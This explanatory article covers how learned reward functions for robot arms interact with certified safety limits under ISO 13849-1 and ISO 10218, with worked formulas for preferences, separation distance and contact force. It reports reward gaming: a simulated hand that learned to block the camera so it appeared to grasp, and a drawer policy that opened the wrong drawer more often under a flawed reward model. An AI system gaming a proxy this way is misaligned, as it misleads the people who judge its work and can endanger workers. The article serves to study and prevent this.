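# Learned reward functions inside certified safety limits for physical robots

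## The robot's task software and its safety system

Industrial robots are motor-driven arms that people can reprogram for different jobs. For most of their history, an engineer wrote or taught every motion, and a fence kept workers out while the arm repeated it. Many arms now work without a fence, within reach of people, and some run on software that developers trained instead of wrote. Training needs a reward function, which is a rule that scores what the robot does. Developers can write this rule by hand or fit it to data, such as demonstrations of the task or people's choices between recordings. A rule fitted to data is called a learned reward. Training produces a policy, a program that turns sensor readings into motion commands and tends towards behaviour that the reward scores highly.

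Engineers usually run a policy on a robot arm with a second set of controls, built to safety standards, rather than try to prove that the policy itself is safe. These controls keep speed, position, distance and force within fixed limits, called the safety envelope, whatever the policy commands. Standards committees developed the rules for the envelope around robots with programmed motions. How much of their reasoning applies to a robot with a learned objective depends on how the policy and the safety controls interact.

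### Two sets of controls in one arm

Many times a second, the policy reads camera images and joint angles and outputs a command, such as moving the gripper at 200 mm/s towards a worker's hand. A motion controller converts the command into motor currents. Meanwhile, the safety controller takes its own readings from the joints, calculates the arm's speed and compares it with a stored limit. If the arm exceeds the limit, the safety controller stops it, cutting power to the motors as a last resort. A safety function is any function whose failure would raise the risk of injury, and speed monitoring and protective stops are two examples.

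ISO 13849-1, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023), defines where the safety-related part of a machine's controls begins and ends. It begins where a safety-related input arises, for example at the cam and roller of a position switch, and ends at the output of the components that switch the power, for example the main contacts of a contactor (a heavy-duty relay). This part may be separate from the ordinary machine controls or built into them, because it is defined by its function, not its location. The standard covers only this part. A policy belongs to the rest of the controls, which are generally much more extensive and serve only normal operation, according to the guide to the standard by the German accident insurers' research institute, IFA (2017).

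An uncertified policy can run on a certified arm because the proof that a speed monitor works concerns the monitor's sensors, logic, wiring and power switches. A developer can replace a hand-written program with a neural network, and later retrain that network, without changing the proof, as long as the network cannot alter the stored limits or prevent or delay a stop.

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose robot models, reports a complaint from industry that safety mechanisms reduce efficiency when they trigger over-cautious stops. If a policy keeps running into its limits, the robot will stop often, which gives its owner a reason to want wider limits.

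It also assumes that a stopped arm is a safe arm. According to IFA, designers need not count the motors as safety-related parts if no hazard remains once the power is off. If gravity can still pull something down, as on a vertical axis, they have to add a safeguard such as a mechanical brake. The assumption holds well enough for an arm that is bolted to the floor and has brakes in its joints, but not for a walking robot. A walking biped falls when its power is cut. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". The biped's controls must actively maintain a safe state, so the software that keeps it on its feet becomes part of what makes a stop safe.

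### Performance Level and Safety Integrity Level

The standards grade safety functions by how rarely they fail in a dangerous way, such as when a speed monitor stops working and nobody notices. ISO 13849-1 uses five Performance Levels (PL), from a (the weakest) to e. IEC 62061, a parallel standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, uses Safety Integrity Levels (SIL), of which general engineering has four and machinery uses only the first three. The failure rates below are those that IFA lists for the Performance Levels.

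| Performance Level | Average dangerous failures per hour | Comparable SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

A function at PL d therefore fails dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. To reach this level, designers must also guard against systematic failures. These are mistakes built into the design, especially its software, and component statistics do not capture them.

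If no standard for the particular machine sets the required level, the designer can derive it from how severe the injury would be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. IFA gives the example of a paper-cutting guillotine. The knife can amputate, the operator reaches into the danger zone in every cycle, and the blade drops too fast to dodge, so the required level is PL e.

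The method IFA describes also allows a reduction by one level where the hazardous event is improbable. This brings the task software back into the safety case, because the manufacturer must justify the reduction by showing either that the ordinary, non-safety controls are reliable, taking possible software errors into account, or that comparable machines with identical safeguards have a good accident record. A manufacturer would struggle to show either for a robot with a newly trained policy.

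The American National Standards Institute notes in *ISO 13849-1:2023* that the risk reduction a designer credits to a safety function covers only that function's own contribution, not the overall risk of the machine. A Performance Level of PL d on a speed monitor therefore describes how often the monitor breaks. It doesn't account for how often the policy drives the arm up to the limit, which also matters in practice. A broken monitor may do no harm before somebody finds the fault if a programmed arm never comes near its speed limit, but the same fault can lead to an overspeed almost at once if a policy reaches the limit every few minutes.

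### How the standards stack up, and who answers for what

Machinery safety standards come in three tiers. ISO 12100, a type-A standard, is in the top tier and sets out general principles for every kind of machine. Under its procedure, the designer first defines the machine's limits, which cover its intended use, the space it moves in, and its lifespan. The designer then identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and reduces them in a set order, first through the design, then through safeguards, and last through information for users.

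ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 are second-tier, or type-B, standards. Either can be used to design a reliable safety function, but ISO 13849-1 does not specify which safety functions a particular machine needs or how reliable each must be. For industrial robots, ISO 10218, a type-C standard, specifies both. Where its provisions differ from those of a type-A or type-B standard, they take precedence for machines built to it.

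ISO 10218 divides the work between two companies. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot maker, whose product counts as partly completed machinery, an arm with no assigned task. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the integrator, the company that adds the gripper, workpieces, software and surroundings and assesses the risks of the result. Neither part sets requirements for the user, usually the employer who runs the finished cell. In the United States, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry group, has filled that gap with a national Part 3 on the use of robot cells, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*. The American edition includes all three parts. ANSI gives its publication date as 29 October 2025, and Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported the release of Part 3 the following January.

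Neither part of the international standard addresses the company that trains the policy, which may be the robot maker, the integrator, the user or an outside supplier. The integrator must still assess the policy as part of the robot application, which Part 2 defines as a machine that comprises the robot system, the workpieces, supporting equipment and the task program. The policy serves as the task program and is not part of the safety-related controls covered by ISO 13849-1. The integrator's risk assessment is the first document to cover both the policy and the certified safety system.

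ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021) gives brief guidance on that assessment, applying the ISO 12100 procedure to machines that use machine learning. In one example, a laser cutter learns which of its 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins will free a cut part from the sheet. Guards keep people away from the cutting table, so the learning adds no hazard and requires no extra measures. In another, a driverless factory truck optimises its own routes in areas where people walk. Learning adds risk here because the truck may drive faster, accelerate harder, change direction suddenly, or enter places without enough clearance. It moves within a boundary set in advance, but its encounters with people there are not predetermined. ISO's remedy is to detect people with sensors, to slow, stop or reroute the truck, and to cap its speed so that contact does no harm.

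ISO's technical report concludes that the ISO 12100 procedure can fully address the risks of machine learning, as long as the manufacturer has specified the intended use and its limits. This conclusion depends partly on the report's scope, which excludes machines designed to act beyond specified limits and machine learning inside safety functions. Within that scope, the reasoning is sound for hazards that a limit can remove, such as excess speed, but it helps an integrator much less with hazards that remain when every limit is respected.

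### What changed in 2025

The previous edition of ISO 10218 dated from 2011, before many robot arms worked outside safety fences. Before revising the standard, ISO published a technical specification in 2016, ISO/TS 15066, on robots that share a workspace with people. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), and appeared in February 2025. Part 2 grew from 72 pages to 223, according to ANSI.

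Much of the growth comes from ISO/TS 15066, most of which ISO moved into Part 2. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new editions clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The 2011 edition named the methods for working close to a robot in one brief section and didn't explain how to carry them out, while the new edition covers three of them at length. In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting (PFL) permits contact but limits its force and pressure. For PFL, the integrator must now measure the force and pressure of contacts and compare them with limits for 29 regions of the body. The main text requires this, but ISO labels the annex containing the limits "informative", meaning it is guidance.

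ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. A light, slow arm may be harmless holding a sponge but dangerous holding a blade. Under the new term, "collaborative application", the integrator has to judge the arm, tool, part and task together. A maker's claim that its arm is safe around people therefore doesn't show that the arm is safe when running a learned policy that somebody installs later, though it is commonly treated as if it did.

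Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions where the 2011 edition required a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, an article from the robot makers' side, which adds that every manufacturer has gaps to close. Several of the new functions bear directly on robots without a fixed path:

- Speed-limit monitoring checks continuously that parts of the robot stay below a set speed.
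- Monitored standstill lets the motors stay powered while the safety controls check that the arm does not move.
- Stopping-time and stopping-distance limiting hold the robot to motions from which it can still stop within a set time or distance.
- Dynamic limiting allows the space open to the robot to change with conditions in the cell.

With a programmed arm, an integrator can measure the stopping distance at the worst point of a known path. A learned policy may move the arm into any posture at any permitted speed, so a stopping-distance limit that the arm enforces in every posture is more useful than a set of measurements. ISO now requires measurements at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of speed, load and reach only for robots that lack such limiting functions.

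Other provisions still fit programmed robots better than those running a learned policy. Part 2 defines an optional high-speed manual mode whose sole purpose is to verify a program. Before production starts, a technician holding an enabling switch watches the arm run through its motions at speed. This check is informative if the arm will repeat those motions in production, but a policy responds to what its cameras see, so one successful run tells the technician little about the next. The new edition also requires checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings, so that an inspector can tell whether anyone has altered a limit. Retraining the policy doesn't change those settings, so the checksum can't reveal it.

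The 2011 edition generally required safety functions to meet PL d or SIL 2, but the required reliability now depends on the robot. Hartmann and colleagues report that PL b or SIL 1 is enough for a Class I robot, whose manipulator weighs at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 N and moves at no more than 250 mm/s. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II and needs PL d or SIL 2. The classes depend only on the hardware, so a robot arm that runs a trained policy has the same requirement as an identical arm that runs a script.

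ISO 10218 covers only working adults in workplaces. It excludes service robots that the public can reach, consumer products for the home, and medical, military and several other uses. For example, it covers an arm that passes parts to an assembly worker, but not the same arm when it passes groceries to a shopper. The standard also covers robots mounted on mobile platforms, but not the hazards of the platform's own travel.

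### An arm that hands parts to a worker

Suppose a factory installs an arm with 20 kg of moving mass beside an assembly bench. The arm picks up 2 kg parts and hands them to a worker, who takes them from the gripper and fits them. The mass alone puts the arm in Class II, however slowly it runs, so its safety functions have to reach PL d or SIL 2. The worker reaches for the gripper repeatedly during the shift, which makes this a collaborative application.

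The robot learned the handover from workers' preferences, and no engineer programmed it or wrote down what a good handover is. The developers recorded many handovers, showed them to workers in pairs and asked which of the two each worker preferred. They fitted a reward to those choices and used it to train the policy that now decides where to offer the part, at what height, how fast to approach and when to let go. Workers may have preferred a quick handover, or one that ends close to the body so that they don't have to reach as far. The reward contains whatever regularities the fitting found in their choices.

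The maker can supply documents showing that the speed monitor and the protective stop reach PL d. The integrator can set the limits, measure contact forces and record the results. This evidence would be the same for an arm that offers the part at chest height and waits for a firm grip as for one that raises it towards the worker's face at a permitted speed, or opens its gripper half a second early over the worker's foot. Certifying the safety limits therefore doesn't establish which of these a robot with a learned objective will do.

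## How a robot learns its objective, and how that goes wrong

The developers of the handover robot fitted its reward to workers' choices between recordings. They could also have fitted it to demonstrations or labelled camera images, or taken it from a large video model. Each method turns evidence into a score, and the robot is then trained to raise that score. If the evidence doesn't cover something, such as how close the gripper may come to a face, the score is unreliable on that point.

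### Demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The developer supplies demonstrations, for example recordings of a person guiding the arm through the task, and usually a list of features. Features are measurable aspects of a motion, such as its duration, the tilt of the object or the distance to a person. The fitting gives each feature a weight, and the reward for a whole motion is the weighted sum:

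R = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the procedure as a loop. The program starts from some initial weights, updates them using the demonstrations, trains a policy to maximise the resulting reward, and repeats. Because people demonstrate imperfectly, many methods assume that the probability of a person producing a motion rises exponentially with its reward, which makes good motions likely but not certain.

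Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, which the textbook calls reward ambiguity. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The recordings look the same whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or does care but had too much else to attend to. In the researchers' model, a feature's weight appears only multiplied by the attention the demonstrator paid to it, so if the attention was zero, every weight fits the data equally well. Standard methods treat the variation as indifference and give the laptop a low weight, so the robot carries the cup upright but too close to the laptop.

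Merker and colleagues treat the variation as a warning sign. Their program measures how much each feature varied across the demonstrations, flags any suspicious variation, and prompts the person to give new demonstrations with those features in mind. In simulation, this recovered the intended reward better than random questions did, and people teaching a real Franka arm gave more informative demonstrations when the program reported what it was uncertain about. The method needs a list of candidate features to start from, so it can't prompt for demonstrations about the distance to a person's face if nobody has listed that feature.

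### Comparisons between recordings

Choosing between two clips is easier than demonstrating a good motion, and a reward function fitted to enough choices can also score clips that nobody has compared. Most methods connect choices to rewards with the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If both clips have the same reward, the probability that A is chosen is one half. It approaches 1 as A's reward increases relative to the other clip's. Fitting the model means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

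Suppose 80 per cent of workers prefer clip A, which shows a faster handover than clip B. Setting P to 0.8 gives exp(R(B) − R(A)) = 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, so R(A) − R(B) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The choices determine only this difference, so adding 100 to both rewards would leave the predicted preference unchanged. The 1.39 measures how consistently people chose A over B, not harm or benefit in any unit that a risk assessment could use.

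Now suppose the reward includes a term for the gripper's distance from the worker's face, multiplied by a weight w, and the gripper stopped 40 cm from the face in every clip. The term adds w × 40 to both rewards and cancels out of the difference, so the data cannot determine w. The fitted value then depends on incidental details such as where the fitting started, and training may bring the gripper closer than 40 cm wherever that makes the handover faster.

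To determine the weight, the developers need pairs of clips that differ in this distance. Merker, Walker and Bobu automate the choice of pairs in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026). Their program focuses the questions on features that earlier teaching covered poorly and shows the person which features to look at. In simulation, it beat the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent with few questions. For the handover robot, someone would still have to stage handovers that end too close to a face, presumably in simulation or with a dummy.

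Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, built a real system of this kind on a UR5e arm. The arm's motions came from 1,000 recorded handovers between people. The researchers then used preferences, with a formula closely related to the one above, to tune four settings: the arm's stiffness, its damping, how far ahead it predicted the receiver's movement, and how hard the receiver had to pull before the gripper let go. Eight participants preferred the tuned settings to random ones in 29 of 40 comparisons.

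The release threshold settled at 7.1, near the bottom of the 5 to 20 range the researchers allowed. They explain that too low a threshold can make the robot drop the object early, and too high a threshold forces the receiver to tug. Receivers notice the tugging in every trial but notice the risk of a drop only if one happens, so their comparisons are likely to favour a low threshold. The researchers had fixed the range in advance, which kept the tuning from going below 5.

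### Success classifiers and video models

A success classifier predicts from a camera image whether the robot has finished the task. The developer trains it on images labelled as success or failure, and its output serves as the reward. *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robots by hand, collected about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images for each task by driving the robot by remote control and pressing a button whenever the scene showed a success. It included near misses, such as a computer memory module pushed halfway in or touching the wrong slot, so that the classifier would accept fewer failures. It froze the classifier before training the policy.

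A false success does lasting damage if developers train on it. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) describes how the failed episode enters the training set as a positive example and the policy learns to imitate it.

A classifier handles one task, but vision-language models, which are large neural networks trained on images and text, can score many because they take a written instruction along with the video. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models on about 45,000 recordings scored from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (a perfect result). Most robot datasets contain mainly successes, so they created failures by pairing a video with an instruction it didn't fulfil or by cutting the video short. They tested 22 models on 2,831 recordings with human-checked labels. The best, their own RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, and GPT-5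 mini, a general-purpose model from 2025, by 0.69.

The team also trained a real WidowX arm on two tasks, with rewards from a person, RoboReward 8B or Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Putting a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
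| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials, a gap of ten percentage points is only two trials, but the overall order matches the models' accuracy in the larger test. Better reward models produced more capable robots, but not necessarily gentler ones, because the five-point scale rates only the final state of the scene. An arm earns a 5 whether it eases a drawer open or yanks it open at the highest permitted speed.

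In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, both to estimate how far a task had progressed and to identify which of two recordings showed the task done better. The comparisons let them use failed attempts, for which a progress score is hard to define.

### When people reward the wrong thing

All these rewards are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want from the robot. Training a robot to score higher on a proxy helps only as far as the proxy matches what people want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a well-known case from 2017, in which researchers trained a simulated claw hand to grasp objects by having people watch it on a screen and judge whether it was holding anything. Because the viewers saw the hand from only one angle, their honest answers rewarded it for appearing to grasp the object, and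 it learned to place itself between the object and the camera.

Workers' judgements of safety have a similar weakness. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) screened 199 records on robots that learn from people's feedback and found 20 studies that measured effects on both the robot and the person. Many were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. Only one of the 20 measured whether people felt safe, and only one measured trust.

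The same team then ran an experiment in virtual reality. Forty-four participants sorted crates that a humanoid robot delivered and took away, and indicated with a thumbs up or down whether it had kept sufficient distance from others. For 21 of them, the question appeared after every third crate the robot carried to the conveyor. The other 23 opened it whenever they wanted. Prompted participants gave about 9 answers each, compared with about 5 for the others. Of the prompted answers, 93 per cent were positive, compared with 78 per cent of the volunteered ones. The volunteered answers were a much better match than the prompted ones for how safe participants later said they had felt. There was only weak evidence that they also matched how close the robot had come to hitting the participant.

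Coroiu and colleagues suggest that the prompted answers were so favourable because the question appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, and because the robots stopped automatically within 1 m of anyone, so the distance was always technically sufficient. The second reason matters for any robot with a safety envelope. If protective stops prevent every collision, raters may approve of a robot that depends on those stops, and a reward function fitted to their answers would score it as highly as a robot that keeps its distance unaided. The experiment didn't test this directly, because its robots used an ordinary navigation program and didn't learn from the answers.

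### Over-optimisation of a flawed reward

A reward model that scores most recordings accurately can still teach a robot the wrong behaviour, because training favours whatever scores highly, including behaviour the model overrates. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a policy for opening the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They continued training the policy in simulation, using as the reward either Robometer's score or the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened.

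Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 per cent. The share of runs in which the arm opened the upper drawer and failed the task rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1 per cent. With the simulator's record as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, a change within the margin of error. The researchers then moved the policies to a real Franka arm without further training and ran 120 trials under each condition.

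| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the wrong drawer and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Developers usually check two things before they trust a reward model, and here both checks gave good results. Task success rose during training, and when Robometer scored a random pair of one successful and one failed run, it gave the success the higher score 85 per cent of the time. But most of the failures were runs that made little progress, which are easy to score low. When the failure was a wrong-drawer run, the figure fell to 54 per cent, little better than chance.

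The mathematics of this kind of training explains the result. Developers usually add a term that keeps the new policy close to the old one. The best policy under that term multiplies the old probability of each motion by exp(r/β), where r is the motion's reward and β is the strength of the term, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With light training, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for the runs it can replace. On the drawer task, the average reward was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, both above the average of 0.32 for all runs.

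As a rough illustration, suppose that β = 1 and every run scores exactly the average of its group, so the remaining failures score about 0.18. The formula then raises successes from 17 to 23 per cent of runs and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 18 per cent, while runs that achieved little become less common. Training on Robometer's scores therefore makes wrong-drawer failures more common in this example, even though Robometer correctly ranks success highest.

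Luo and colleagues used this rule to derive a test that developers can run before training. Developers run the initial policy, label each outcome, score it with the reward model and compare the averages. The test was correct in all nine of the team's studies, although the team made two of the predictions after the fact. It takes between 120 and 512 runs, against 5,040 for a single round of training. The team also found a way to repair training in simulation by moving every object that the instruction doesn't mention back to its starting place, rendering the images again and scoring those. With this change, wrong-drawer failures on the real arm came to 10.8 per cent.

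The test works only for failures that somebody has thought to label. The wrong drawer is an obvious one, but a gripper that opens half a second early over a worker's foot is less obvious. Finding such cases is a task for hazard analysis.

### Situations outside the training data

A reward model also has to score scenes and motions unlike any in its training data. Training a policy produces more of these, because the policy tries things that no demonstrator did. In the *RoboReward* tests, GPT-5's average error was 0.28 points on recordings from one laboratory and 1.37 on those from another. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, had an error of 1.39 points on recordings of a two-armed robot in Tokyo. An integrator therefore can't tell from a good overall average how well a reward model will work in a particular cell.

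In one of Liang and colleagues' experiments, a real arm trained with the smaller RoboReward model succeeded 55 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent when trained with Robometer. RoboReward had often given the maximum reward when the arm picked up the wrong object. Liang's team had trained Robometer to give no reward for the wrong task, using videos paired with instructions for a different one. Luo's team later found that Robometer still made a similar error with the drawers, where the action was right and only the object was wrong. They recommend adding examples of this kind to the training data. Such additions fix faults that developers have already found, but unfamiliar scenes may reveal others.

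### Where the reward acts once the robot is at work

What a test of the finished robot proves depends on whether the reward still has any influence after installation.

Often developers use the reward only during training. The drawer policies, for example, ran on the real arm without Robometer. If the developer also freezes the policy, an inspector can test exactly the program that will run in the factory. The results stay relevant as long as the program, the arm and the surroundings stay the same. Flaws in the reward still affect how the policy behaves, but a frozen policy doesn't change while people look for them.

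Other robots use the reward while they run. A planner proposes several motions, uses a model of the world to predict where each would lead, scores the predictions and carries out the best one. Over-optimisation then becomes a problem in daily operation, because the planner searches for a high score in every new scene, including scenes that nobody tested. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, if the set of possible policies is large, an imperfect world model will almost unavoidably rank some policy above a better one. A corresponding result holds for imperfect rewards. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a planner can avoid a weaker form of the problem, which supports planning only a short way ahead. Because the reward is part of the operating software, editing it changes the robot's behaviour at once, even if no other file changes. Test results therefore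 apply only to the combination of reward, world model and planner settings that was tested.

The hardest case for certification is a reward or policy that keeps changing after installation. In the *Robometer* experiment, training on the real arm raised success from 20 to 85 per cent in 45 minutes or less. A robot that learns this fast could behave quite differently within hours of passing its acceptance test. Coroiu and colleagues point out that workers also respond to the robot as it adapts to them, so each round of feedback reflects habits that the previous round helped to form. For example, a worker who has got used to quick handovers may start reaching in earlier. The owner has to decide how much change calls for a new test, whether or not the law requires a new approval.

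### Why a penalty is not a limit

Developers could try to solve these problems by adding safety terms to the reward that subtract points for speeding, collisions and coming too close to people. This helps, but it doesn't rule out harm, because an action that loses points can still have the highest total reward.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulation study of an arm moving among pillars, awards 5.0 points for reaching the goal and deducts 0.05 for every time step and another 0.2 for every step inside a pillar. Counting only the two penalties, cutting through a pillar for one step scores higher than going around it whenever the detour would take more than four extra steps. It takes 25 collision penalties to cancel the bonus for reaching the goal. The researchers let the arm continue after a collision because, in early trials that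 stopped at the first collision, the policy without their additional safety term ended up colliding every time.

Raising the collision penalty can instead keep a robot from doing its task. *Trajectory First* (2025) greatly increased the penalty for a robot learning to press a button, and a standard training method produced policies that never touched the button. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in four-legged robots that carry a load through a gate together. If the penalty is too large, they may wander in front of the gate and never go through.

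Sometimes no penalty weight on risk will lead a robot to the best permitted behavior. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small mathematical example in which the task is to minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below 0.5. Here x could represent how boldly a robot moves, cos(x) the time it loses and sin(x) the risk. The best permitted choice is x = π/6, where sin(x) is exactly 0.5.

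Replacing the limit with a penalty changes the task to minimising cos(x) + c × sin(x), where c is a fixed weight. The graph is a hump, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the answer is x = π/2, where the risk is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the answer is x = 0, with no risk but the greatest possible loss of time. No value of c gives x = π/6. For convex problems, a suitable weight does exist, though finding it can take many training runs. Problems involving neural networks are rarely convex.

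Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the limit in the training problem and letting the training procedure adjust the penalty for exceeding it until the policy meets the limit. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) takes this approach, keeping collisions and other unwanted outcomes separate from the reward, each with its own limit. In the gate experiment, methods of this type collided far less often than training on the reward alone. They improve on a fixed penalty, but the limit normally applies to an average during training, not to each movement the robot makes afterwards. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a policy can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data.

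In *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024) tested safety penalties on a real arm. They first trained two policies in simulation to grasp a cube, one with an ordinary reward and one with added penalties for collisions, for exceeding a joint-speed limit, and for colliding at more than 250 mm/s. They took the 250 mm/s threshold from ISO 10218. Each speed penalty was 0.5 points, and gripping the cube earned 5. They then ran both policies on a UR5 arm, with 20 tests in each condition.

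The policy with the penalties was better at the task. It succeeded in 25 per cent of tests without an obstacle, against 15 per cent for the other policy, and in 16 per cent against 0 with one. It also hit the obstacle less often. But it broke the joint-speed limit more often, 1.05 times per test against 0.20 without the obstacle and 2.05 against 0.26 with it. Abbas and colleagues attribute this partly to inaccurate physics in the simulator. The samples are small, and a better simulator might well reverse the result. Even so, the penalties applied only during training, so the reward could not correct the policy when the real arm moved differently from the simulated one.

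A safety-rated speed monitor, by contrast, stops the real arm at the limit however much reward the policy was about to earn. Penalties are still useful because a policy that has learned to stay well below the limit will cause fewer stops. Developers can also train the policy with the limit or a safety filter already in place. But a limit can only apply to a quantity that someone has specified and that safety-rated sensors can measure. Speed meets both conditions, but keeping a set distance from a worker's face requires a sensor that can find the worker.

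## Limits on speed, distance and contact force

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) and power and force limiting (PFL) are two methods for letting people work close to a moving robot. SSM relies on keeping them apart, while PFL relies on keeping contact gentle. Both turn a judgement about injury into quantities that a safety controller can check, such as distance or speed. Integrators often calculate the settings for a particular cell from motions they know in advance, but a learned policy doesn't provide such motions.

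### Keeping a distance

The central quantity in SSM is the protective separation distance, which ISO defined in its 2016 specification as the shortest distance it permits between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. The distance has to cover everything that happens between the moment a sensor picks up the person and the moment the robot stands still. The person keeps walking throughout. The robot carries on at full speed while the safety controls react, and then travels a little further while it brakes. Designers add an allowance for how far a hand or arm can intrude before the sensor detects it, and another for measurement error:

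S = v(person) × (reaction time + braking time) + v(robot) × reaction time + ½ × v(robot) × braking time + allowances

The factor of one half is there because a robot that brakes evenly averages half its initial speed while stopping. The table shows the result for a person walking straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s and a reaction time of 0.1 s. Braking takes 0.3 s at the higher robot speed and 0.1 s at the lower.

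| Part of the distance | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 0.32 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.01 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m | 0.56 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of each total. Slowing the robot to a quarter of its speed only about halves the distance, and most of that reduction comes from the person having less time to walk. Even a robot that barely moves would need 0.36 m, which covers the allowances and a tenth of a second of walking.

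The handover arm therefore can't put a part into a worker's hand under SSM alone. It would have to stop short and let the worker reach for the part, or switch to PFL for the last stretch. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes control schemes that switch between the two methods according to distance. These schemes can move the robot faster than PFL alone, because most versions of PFL are designed as if contact were always possible and keep the robot slow even when nobody is near.

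The formula and the walking speed agree with the standards. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO moved the SSM calculation from the 2016 specification into Annex L of ISO 10218-2, which is binding. For people's approach speeds, ISO cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, although a newer edition came into force in November 2024. According to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, by the safety equipment maker Pilz, the newer edition sets the distance as the total response time multiplied by 1.6 m/s for a walking person or 2.0 m/s for a moving arm or hand, plus supplements. If the result at 2.0 m/s exceeds 0.5 m, the designer may recalculate with 1.6 m/s, as long as the final distance is at least 0.5 m. Both totals in the table satisfy this rule.

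The 2024 edition also has a calculation for moving hazards, which adds the distance that the hazard itself covers. BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855* (2024) lists this calculation among the main changes and describes it as meant for mobile applications. For a robot that holds 1.0 m/s until it brakes, the added distance is 0.25 m, the sum of the two robot entries in the first column.

In a factory, the distance is usually set as a zone on the floor. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes cells in which a horizontal laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both are clear, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field. This kind of scanner detects a person's presence but can't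 measure the height of their hands or face.

### Permitting contact

The standards for PFL set different force limits for transient and quasi-static contact. In transient contact, the robot briefly hits a body part that can move away. In quasi-static contact, or clamping, it traps the body part against something else, such as a bench. People tolerate a short blow better than sustained squeezing, so on most of the body the force limits for transient contact are twice those for clamping.

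To turn a force limit into a speed limit, ISO models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass represents the robot, the other the body part, and the spring represents the flesh. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the derivation. The force peaks when the spring is at its shortest, and at that moment both masses move at the same speed. By then the pair has lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where v is the speed of approach and μ, the reduced mass, comes from

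1/μ = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot)

The spring has stored this energy. A spring of stiffness k under a force F holds F²/2k, and setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within F:

v = F / √(μk)

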